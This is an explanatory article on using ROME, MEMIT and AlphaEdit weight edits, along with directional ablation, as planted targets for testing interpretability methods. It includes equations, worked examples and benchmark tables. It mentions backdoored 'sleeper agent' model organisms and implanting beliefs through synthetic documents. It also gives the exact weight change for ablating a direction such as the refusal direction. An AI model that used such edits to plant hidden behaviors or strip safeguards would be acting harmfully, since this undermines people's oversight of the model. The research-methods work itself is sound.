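# Locate-then-edit weight edits as planted targets for testing interpretability methods

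## What a planted target is, and how a language model recalls a fact

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Some of its methods are meant to find where a model stores a piece of knowledge, or what that knowledge is. One way to test such a method is to put something into a model and see whether the method finds it. The standard example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They changed a single weight matrix of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the edited model continued with St. Peter's Basilica.

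A *planted target* is a fact or behavior that researchers deliberately put into a model so that they can score a method for finding it against a known answer. The Eiffel Tower's new location in the edited model is one example. Whoever made the edit has a record of the layer (18 of 48), the particular matrix in that layer, the subject "Eiffel Tower", the *original object* Paris and the *edited object* Rome. They can give the model to a researcher who knows nothing about the edit, ask where the change is and what it is, and check the answer against this record.

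Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the technique behind the edit, is a *locate-then-edit* method. Such methods first choose a layer, then compute a weight change there that makes the model output a new fact. The change is *local by construction* because ROME modifies only the chosen matrix, however the model stored the tower's location. The answer key for the edit is therefore certain, but by itself it doesn't show how the model stored the original location, Paris.

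### Why a known answer is worth having, and what it may cost

Nobody has such a record for what a model learned in training. Training adjusts all the weights many times, and no log links the tower's real location to particular ones. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, ground-truth explanations for language models are often unavailable, and the existing benchmarks of human-annotated rationales cover few tasks and domains. Annotators can mark the words in a text that justify an answer, but they can't mark the weights a model used to produce it.

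Redundancy makes this worse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may represent the same information in many components, so a component that strongly affects the answer may still be a small part of the mechanism. A method can return a specific location that is wrong or incomplete, and inspecting the model won't reveal the error.

Planting facts is part of the wider practice of building *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a particular behavior so that they can study the behavior or methods for finding it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) treats such behaviors as simplified proxies for the undesired ones that emerge on their own. But a proxy may be easier to find than the behavior it stands for.

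There is some evidence that it is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three tools that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) on behaviors that nobody had planted. The result was negative, although similar tools had clearly helped auditors of narrowly fine-tuned models. The paper's explanation is that a fine-tuned quirk leaves an out-of-place concept in the activations that a tool can detect. A natural behavior depends on some ordinary feature of the context, and the tools' outputs usually don't include the link between that feature and the behavior. The link may still be present in the activations, and better tools might reveal it.

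Planting can also leave a shortcut to discovering the fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted facts by *synthetic document finetuning*, training a model on many generated documents that presuppose a chosen claim. Asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to discover the implanted fact. The researchers trace this to quirks of the documents and advise against letting the generating model describe the claim as surprising. An auditor can therefore find the fact with that question while learning very little about the model's internals.

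The training method also matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared training methods and found no consistent order of difficulty across families of organisms, interpretability techniques and model architectures, except that one "integrated" method often produced organisms that were harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore sets several conditions for a valid testbed, including that the organism must show the planted behavior reliably and stay about as capable as the model it came from. The paper also checks whether earlier projects reported how natural their organisms' activations were. Two prominent projects, the "sleeper agents" with a hidden trigger and a model with a concealed objective, did not report this.

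A ROME edit needs no generated documents, so it avoids that shortcut. But it is also unusual, because the whole change is made at once and in one matrix.

### The parts of a transformer that an edit touches

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Meng and colleagues describe one layer's effect on a token's vector as a sum:

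$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + a + m$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the vector before and after the layer, $a$ is the contribution of *attention* and $m$ is the contribution of the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, and in models of the GPT type a token can draw only on itself and on the tokens before it. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies its input $x$ by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

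$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

Because layers add to the stream, what layer 18 writes can still be present at layer 40. Later layers can use this information, but its persistence makes it harder to tell which layer wrote it.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the MLP's two matrices act as a memory. In their account, each neuron has a key in the first matrix, which matches some pattern in the text, and a value in the second, which pushes the output toward certain next words. The MLP's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how strongly its key matched. To check the claim about keys, they sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each one. The students found at least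 one pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a time range or fragments about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best fragment only about 3.5 percent of the time, far above chance (0.0004 percent) but far below what a lookup table would give. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer. In at least about 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of them, so these layers seldom retrieve what they store from a single neuron.

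*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a key-value memory. Meng and colleagues keep this idea but treat the whole second matrix as one linear memory. The *key* is the vector $k$ that enters the matrix, the *value* is the vector it returns, and individual neurons need not represent anything. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) This is the sense that matters for editing. A *rank-one update*, one column vector times one row vector, responds to a single input direction and writes a single output direction, which is enough to attach a new value to one key.

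*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tests ROME's limits, explains how such a memory could produce "Paris" from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in". When the model processes "Tower", it has not yet reached "is located in", so it cannot single out the location. The MLPs therefore write many kinds of information about the tower into the residual stream at that token. Later, at the word "in", attention selects the location from that information. Meng and colleagues hypothesized the same process, with the MLPs of the middle layers writing the information at the last token of the subject's name.

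### Facts as triples, and the CounterFact tests

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and swaps the object. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 such swaps. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Every new object is false and has a low probability compared with the true one before the edit, so a model cannot pass the test just because it already gave the new object a high probability.

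Three tests recur in the literature. The *rewriting* test measures whether the model now finds the new object more probable than the original one on the prompt used for the edit. The *paraphrase* test makes the same comparison on two rewordings of that prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The *neighborhood* test checks that answers haven't changed on ten prompts about similar subjects that share the original object, here other institutions based in Ankara. Without the neighborhood test, crude methods would seem to work very well. For example, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL passed the rewriting test every time, but it lowered the neighborhood score from the unedited model's 78 percent to 40 percent.

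Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, rescaled these tests to run from 0 to 1. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^*) - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

where $o^*$ is the edited object. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighborhood score is 1 if the edited object's probability on neighboring subjects has not moved and 0 if it has moved as far as it could.

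The prompts that test for the new fact all name the subject, so they don't show whether the edit works without the name. The LessWrong post found that the Eiffel Tower edit works only when the prompt contains the tower's name. Without it, the model behaves as if it had not been edited. One such prompt produced text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced text placing the Eiffel Tower there. The key-value view predicts this, since the model retrieves the new value using a key it computes from the words "Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction and that the reverse statement needs a second edit. As a planted target, the edit is therefore closer to a changed response to a name than to a changed belief about Rome.

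### Causal tracing

Later tests use a few tools for looking inside a model. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether a property can be easily read from them. The *logit lens* multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix to show which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *Activation patching* replaces chosen activations with values from another run and measures how the output changes. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe or a lens can recover information the model never uses, whereas patching tests for an effect on the output.

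*Causal tracing*, the localization method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside ROME, is a form of patching. It uses three kinds of run, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves all the internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the tokens that name the Space Needle, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001. The third run starts from the same noise, but the researcher replaces the corrupted state at one token and one layer with the clean one and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carried information about the answer. Repeating this for each token and layer gives a map of which states carry such information.

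The tracing effect of the state $v_{(t,\ell)}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

that is, the probability of the right object with the restored state, minus its probability without. Suppose some restoration lifted "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462. The effect would be 0.461, half of the 0.922 that the noise had destroyed. Hase and colleagues use this fraction, so that facts the model knows well and facts it barely knows are comparable.

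The map depends on the strength of the noise and on the window, the number of neighboring layers restored together. The noise has to be strong because weaker noise does too little damage for a restoration to repair. Meng and colleagues set it at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Restoring the output of one MLP usually has almost no effect, so they used a window of ten layers, and Hase and colleagues use five by default. With a window of ten, a peak plotted at layer 17 shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22, so the map is less precise than it looks.

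Averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring windows of MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring windows of attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. This difference is the main evidence that middle-layer MLPs play a role in recalling facts. A second peak, mostly due to attention, appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. Individual facts can differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

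### Three questions inside "where is the fact?"

Asked where the Eiffel Tower edit is, a researcher might answer any of three different questions.

The edit changed the second MLP matrix of layer 18. This is known from the record of the edit and is true whether or not the model is running.

While the model runs, the edit first takes effect in the output of layer 18, at the last token of the tower's name. From there the information passes up the residual stream, and attention moves it to the end of the prompt. A logit lens that found "Rome" at the final token in layer 35 would correctly show a state that carries the information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the edited weights are there. Which states carry the information also depends on the prompt. If the tower's name never appears, the new association may have no effect, even though the matrix is still changed.

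Finding where a change would succeed means trying it, and the answer depends on what counts as success. Meng and colleagues also tried to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by fine-tuning the attention weights of layer 33. The model then completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it described a symbol of France and went on to mention Paris. Judged only on the original prompt, layer 33 would have seemed a good place for the edit.

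Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing is about where a running model carries factual information, which is a separate question from where best to intervene, since many layers may be able to store a fact even if only some do. Whether tracing results help predict the best place to intervene has to be measured.

Planting a target establishes in advance only which weights changed. If the edit was at layer 18 and a tracing map of the edited model peaks at layer 25, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly found information that layer 18 wrote and later layers passed on. Knowing which weights changed is not enough to distinguish these cases unless the test specifies which question the method was supposed to answer.

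## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into chosen weights

To make GPT-2 XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME needs a layer to edit, a key that stands for the tower and a value that leads the model to answer "Rome". A formula then gives the new weight matrix. Meng and colleagues report that the edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### Choosing the layer and computing the key

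Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 because it lies at the center of the MLP effects in their causal tracing maps. They also tried other layers and tokens, and found that edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18 and at the last token of the subject's name. The remaining steps compute an update in the same way for any layer.

ROME takes the key from the subject's last token, here "Tower". Because attention has already mixed in earlier words, the key varies with the text before the name. ROME therefore puts several short texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and averages the resulting keys:

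$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Meng and colleagues used 20 random prefixes generated by the model, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without these prefixes, the overall score (the harmonic mean of the rewriting, paraphrase and neighborhood scores) fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using more or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

Every text ends with the subject's name, so the key contains no information about the relation. Editing the tower's height or architect would use the same key as editing its location.

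### Finding a value that produces the new answer

There is no formula for the value $v_*$, because its effect on the answer passes through the 29 layers above layer 18. ROME finds it by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step so as to lower a loss. At each step it substitutes a candidate vector $z$ for the MLP's output at the subject's last token, runs the rest of the model, and computes

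$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the edited object $o^*$ ("Rome") a high probability after the prompt $p$, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The second term uses the KL divergence to measure how much the substitution changes the model's predicted probabilities after a prompt $p'$ of the form "Eiffel Tower is a". It penalizes changes so that the model still treats the tower as a tower. The factor $\beta$ sets how much this second term counts. The search does not change the model's weights.

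The optimization runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, which would correspond to a probability of about 95 percent for "Rome" if the second term were zero. Models usually assign much lower probabilities to facts they learned in training. In the 1,000 known facts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27 percent. After a ROME edit, the new object was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the original one on the prompt used for the edit, and 63 points more probable on paraphrases. An interpretability method that finds such an edit has therefore had an unusually strong signal to detect.

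### Solving for the new matrix

ROME now needs a matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise behaves as much like the old matrix $W$ as possible. Put the keys of everything the layer already stores side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the matching values as the columns of $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit, the matrix that minimizes $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

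$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The new matrix solves the same problem with one added condition:

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

The standard technique for such a problem adds the condition to the objective with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(W'k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the earlier equation removes $V$, which nobody knows, and leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, where $C = KK^T$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, produces the ROME update:

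$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Finally, the condition $W'k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the target value $v_*$ and the old matrix's output for $k_*$, and it sets the output direction of the update. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ sets the input direction, and the denominator scales the update so that the new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$.

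$C$ is the uncentered covariance of ordinary keys, which sums the products $kk^T$ without subtracting the average key. It is large in directions that ordinary keys use often or strongly. Nobody can list all the keys a layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model computed while processing Wikipedia articles. The sample included keys for all kinds of tokens, not only names. The scale of the estimate doesn't matter, because doubling $C$ halves $C^{-1}k_*$ and doubles $\Lambda$, so the edit stays the same.

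In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10 million weights. A rank-one update can change all of them, but one column of 1,600 numbers and one row of 6,400 determine every change.

### A worked example with two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two entries each and $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, as if the layer had received the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. The edit should map $k_* = (1,1)$ to $v_* = (3,1)$.

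The old matrix returns $(1,1)$ for this key, so the missing part is $(2,0)$. The input direction is $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and $\Lambda = (2,0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0)$. The update is

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding this update to $W$ makes it map $k_*$ exactly to $(3,1)$. The update also moves the output for the common key $(1,0)$ by 0.4 and for the rare key $(0,1)$ by 1.6.

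Most of the change falls on the rare key because the common key counts four times in the squared error. If the first row of the update is $(a, b)$, the edit requires $a + b = 2$, and the squared error on the old keys is $4a^2 + b^2$. An even split, with $a = b = 1$, gives an error of 5, and putting the whole change on the rare key gives 4. The minimum is 3.2, at $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.6$. ROME solves the same minimization problem in 6,400 dimensions, so it writes mainly into directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

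This protects the average token better than it protects an obscure subject whose key lies in one of those directions. Similar subjects are also at risk because their keys resemble the edited subject's key, which is why Meng and colleagues chose such subjects for CounterFact's neighborhood prompts.

### What r-ROME corrected

The code that Meng and colleagues released did not quite follow their formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key $k_o$ of the bare prompt, without any prefix, in others:

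$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

When both keys in the denominator are the same, the denominator is always positive. When they differ, it can come close to zero, and the update becomes enormous. In the two-dimensional example, let the bare key be $k_o = (1, -0.2)$. The denominator is then only 0.05, and the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 40 \\ 6 & 24 \end{pmatrix}$$

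This matrix still gives the bare key the right value, but it ruins the output for nearly every other key. Some ROME edits did similar damage to real models, and a single edit could leave a model repeating one word.

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. On 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it raised the paraphrase score from 96.3 to 99.1 percent and the neighborhood score from 75.8 to 80.6 percent. The difference was much larger when Gupta and colleagues made the 5,000 edits one after another in the same model. In that test, the rewriting score was 62 percent with the original code and 98 percent with r-ROME.

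*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the collapse to the same mismatch. With averaged keys throughout, the model no longer collapsed, but the edits that had previously broken it mostly failed. The test prompts had no prefix, and for these subjects the key without a prefix is very different from the averaged key. When each test prompt was given a random prefix, GPT-2 XL passed the rewriting test on all these cases but the paraphrase test on only 17 percent.

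Anyone using ROME edits as planted targets should therefore check which version of the code produced them, because an update a hundred times too large is easy to find whatever fact it encodes.

### MEMIT spreads many facts over several layers

ROME's condition $W'k_* = v_*$ covers one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wanted to write thousands at once, so they replaced the strict condition with a second error term. The new matrix minimizes

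$$\|W'K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|W'K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

where $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ hold the new ones. The same steps as before (set the derivative to zero, then subtract the equation for the old matrix) give

$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

Each column of $R$ is the part of one new value that the unedited weights don't already produce. $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old associations count. Raising $\lambda$ better preserves the model's other behavior but weakens the edits.

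*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, in which ROME treats the new fact as an exact constraint and MEMIT treats it as a least-squares error. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, MEMIT's formula gives an update in the same direction as ROME's but only five ninths as large, so it maps $k_*$ to about $(2.1, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$. If the old keys counted ten times as much, MEMIT's update would be only one ninth as large as ROME's.

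MEMIT makes up for this by editing several layers in turn. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had implicated the MLPs. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a vector $z_i$ for each fact $i$. If $z_i$ replaced the residual stream at layer 8 and the subject's last token, the model would give the new answer. MEMIT then updates layer 3, which is meant to close one sixth of the gap between the current layer 8 state and $z_i$. It runs the model again, because the keys in the later layers have changed, and updates layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap. This continues up to layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest of the gap.

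For a batch of $n$ facts, MEMIT gives each edited layer an update of rank at most $n$. The update is a sum of one column-times-row term per fact, but every row depends on all the keys in the batch through the inverse matrix, so the term for one fact would be slightly different if the other facts in the batch changed. A single fact produces a rank-one update in each of six layers, so the record of the edit lists six correct locations. A researcher scoring a localization method on MEMIT edits has to decide in advance whether naming one of the six is enough.

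### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT's update is a compromise between preserving old associations and storing new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent any damage to the old ones. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and looked for its null space, the set of input directions orthogonal to all of these keys. An update that acts only on those directions leaves the output for these keys unchanged.

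To find these directions, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the reference keys use it. The method puts the eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues in a matrix $\hat{U}$ and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$, which removes every other direction. The update is then

$$\Delta = R K_1^T P \,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

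where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits don't overwrite them, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the update small.

With $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ there is no unused direction, and AlphaEdit could not make the example edit at all. Suppose the second entry were 0.001 instead of 1. The projection would then keep only the second direction, and the formula would give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

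The output for the common key $(1,0)$ does not change. The output for $k_*$ moves halfway to its target, to $(2,1)$, because of the penalty on large updates.

Eigenvalues in real models are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate even for the reference keys, and it covers other keys only to the extent that they resemble the reference keys. After 2,000 edits of Llama 3 8B, the neighborhood score had dropped from 89 to 68 percent. That is well above MEMIT's 52 percent, but a 21-point drop is large for a method meant to leave other facts unchanged.

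### How often the edits succeed

ROME was first tested one edit at a time, with a fresh copy of the model for each fact. On GPT-2 XL, it passed the rewriting test on essentially every CounterFact record and the paraphrase test on 96 percent, and the neighborhood score fell by less than three points. Volunteers found text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

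Editing the same model repeatedly was much harder. ROME worked well on GPT-J for up to ten edits but was already deteriorating at 32. MEMIT could make 10,000 edits in one batch, but it did poorly on Llama 3 when Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the most recent broad test, reported in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores on the models Fang and colleagues had used, then tried the method on five others. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

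| Editor | Model | Edits in the same model | Rewriting | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100 | 96 | 75 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 50 | 50 | 50 | Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000, one batch | 99 | 89 | 74 | Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues |
| r-ROME | GPT-J | 5,000, one by one | 98 | 96 | 60 | Gupta and colleagues |
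| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches | 66 | 65 | 52 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches | 99 | 94 | 68 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 3B | 2,000, in batches | 100 | 89 | 80 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000, in batches | 97 | 91 | 66 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | Gemma 2 2B | 2,000, in batches | 45 | 48 | 55 | Suresh and Hariharan |
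| AlphaEdit | Phi-3 3.8B | 2,000, in batches | 49 | 50 | 50 | Suresh and Hariharan |

Scores near 50 percent on all three tests are a warning sign that the model has stopped making sense. Each test compares two objects, so such a model will pass about half the time.

Suresh and Hariharan attribute the failure on Gemma 2 to a normalization step that the model applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. This step rescales what the edit writes, but AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the new value arrives unchanged. For Phi-3, they suspect that the code mishandles the model's differently arranged weight matrices. But even before editing, Phi-3 gave the false object a higher probability 46 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 22 percent for the three original models, and it barely distinguished "Paris" from "Berlin" as an answer. The Phi-3 result is therefore probably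 due to a fault in the test setup rather than to a difficulty in editing the model.

AlphaEdit also failed after enough edits. At 5,000 edits, the rewriting score was between 48 and 49 percent on all four models that Suresh and Hariharan edited that many times. At 10,000 it was back at 98 percent on GPT-J, which they could not explain. The edited models also generated incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even where the probability scores were excellent, and it is unclear whether the editing or the released code caused this. The study used only models from 2024 or earlier, so its results may not hold for models released in 2025 and 2026, especially those with a different normalization.

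A planted target usually needs only one edit, which avoids most of these problems. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made single edits with ROME and r-ROME in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the older GPT models. They kept 100 successful edits for each of 31 relations. Keeping only successful edits is a sensible way to build a test set, but we can't tell from those edits how often an attempt fails.

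### What is local by construction and what isn't

Within the edited matrix, ROME adds to the output for any key $k$ the vector

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$$

This is always a multiple of $\Lambda$, and the size of the multiple depends only on the component of $k$ along $C^{-1}k_*$. So the matrix, the input direction and the output direction are all fixed and known. Other keys can still receive part of the edit. In the two-dimensional example, the common key got 20 percent of the full change and the rare key got 80 percent.

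The content of the edit is less local, because gradient descent chose $v_*$ for its effect on the final answer, which depends on how all the later layers respond to it. As a result, $v_*$ may not resemble the vector that the model writes for a building it learned was in Rome. Later layers can also respond to the new value, although their weights haven't changed. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the edited model wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond". The edit contained nothing about lakes, so that connection came from the model's unchanged weights.

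Because the key identifies only the subject, an edit can also distort answers to other questions about that subject. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, asked edited models such questions. If the edit made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, they might ask when Microsoft was founded. Unedited GPT-J gave the edited object (here, Steve Jobs) an average probability of 0.6 percent on these questions. The average rose to 54 percent after a ROME edit and 33 percent after a MEMIT edit. ROME's loss includes only one prompt, "Eiffel Tower is a", meant to limit such side effects.

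Editing one fact can also overwrite another with the same subject and relation. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, give the example of the Roman Empire, which lay in both Europe and Asia. An edit that changes Europe to Africa may also replace Asia, because both answers depend on the same key. The weight change in such cases is as local as in an edit without this side effect.

This locality comes from the editing method. ROME would also make a rank-one change to one matrix at layer 5 or layer 30, whether or not the edit worked well there. MEMIT changes six layers of GPT-J because the researchers specified those six. An interpretability method that correctly identifies layer 18 for the Eiffel Tower edit has recovered the researchers' choice of layer.

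The choice of direction may also make an edit easier to find than a learned fact. $C^{-1}$ steers the change toward input directions that ordinary text rarely uses, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to such directions. Youssef and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the update nearly coincides with the strongest single component of the edited matrix. Training has no rule that puts facts in rarely used directions, so a method that detects unusual directions could do well on these edits and still miss facts the model learned in training.

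## How removing a direction from the weights plants a behavior

ROME and MEMIT add an association to a model. Researchers can also plant a behavior by removing a direction from the weights, so that the model can no longer write that direction into its residual stream. They record the direction they removed, and the edit changes weights in every layer.

### From two sets of texts to a direction

A *steering direction* is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts or texts. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, computed one for the length of a model's reasoning. They collected answers to 1,000 grade-school math problems from models that write out their reasoning first. One set had more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer and the other had fewer than 100. At each layer they averaged the residual stream over the reasoning tokens in each set and subtracted:

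$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{long}} - \bar{x}_{\text{short}}$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being about math, mostly cancels out. Adding a small multiple of $v$ to the stream while the model ran lengthened the reasoning in all three models tested, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning.

*Directional ablation* removes the direction altogether. Let $r$ be $v$ scaled to length 1. The number $r^Tx$ is then the component of an activation $x$ along $r$, and

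$$x' = x - r\,r^Tx$$

has no such component. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make this change at every token and every layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. A single layer would not be enough, because later layers could write the direction back.

### The same removal in the weights

Arditi and colleagues show that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect. It replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

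$$W' = W - r\,r^TW$$

These matrices are the embeddings and, in each layer, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. Any bias added to their outputs needs the same correction.

To see why the two forms agree, write $P = I - rr^T$, so that $Px$ is $x$ without its component along $r$. Both models start from an embedding that $P$ has already cleaned. Suppose that at some later point both have the same stream $x$, with no component along $r$, so $Px = x$. The next attention or MLP block reads $x$, computes some internal vector $k$ and writes $Wk$. Removing $r$ at run time then gives

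$$P(x + Wk) = Px + PWk = x + PWk$$

The edited model has $PW$ in place of $W$, so it computes $x + PWk$ without any intervention. The two streams are equal again, and the same argument applies to every later block up to the output.

For a small example, take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and let $W$ be the identity matrix. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

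and $r^TW' = (0, 0)$. The input $(0.6, 0.8)$, which the old matrix passed on unchanged, now produces zero. The input $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to $r$, still comes out as $(0.8, -0.6)$. Any other input loses only its part along $r$, so $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.64, -0.48)$.

The proof assumes that a matrix's output goes straight into the stream. Gemma 2 normalizes the output first, and Suresh and Hariharan blamed this step for AlphaEdit's failure on that model. The normalization multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can bring the removed direction back. If the factors were 1 and 2, the clean output $(0.8, -0.6)$ would become $(0.8, -1.2)$, with a component of $-0.48$ along $r$.

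### One direction, every layer

The change to each matrix, $-r\,(W^Tr)^T$, has rank one, like a ROME update. Its column is always $r$, and its row, $W^Tr$, is the input direction that made the original matrix write along $r$. The edit therefore changes the matrix's output on any text that would have made it write $r$, while a ROME edit targets the key of one subject.

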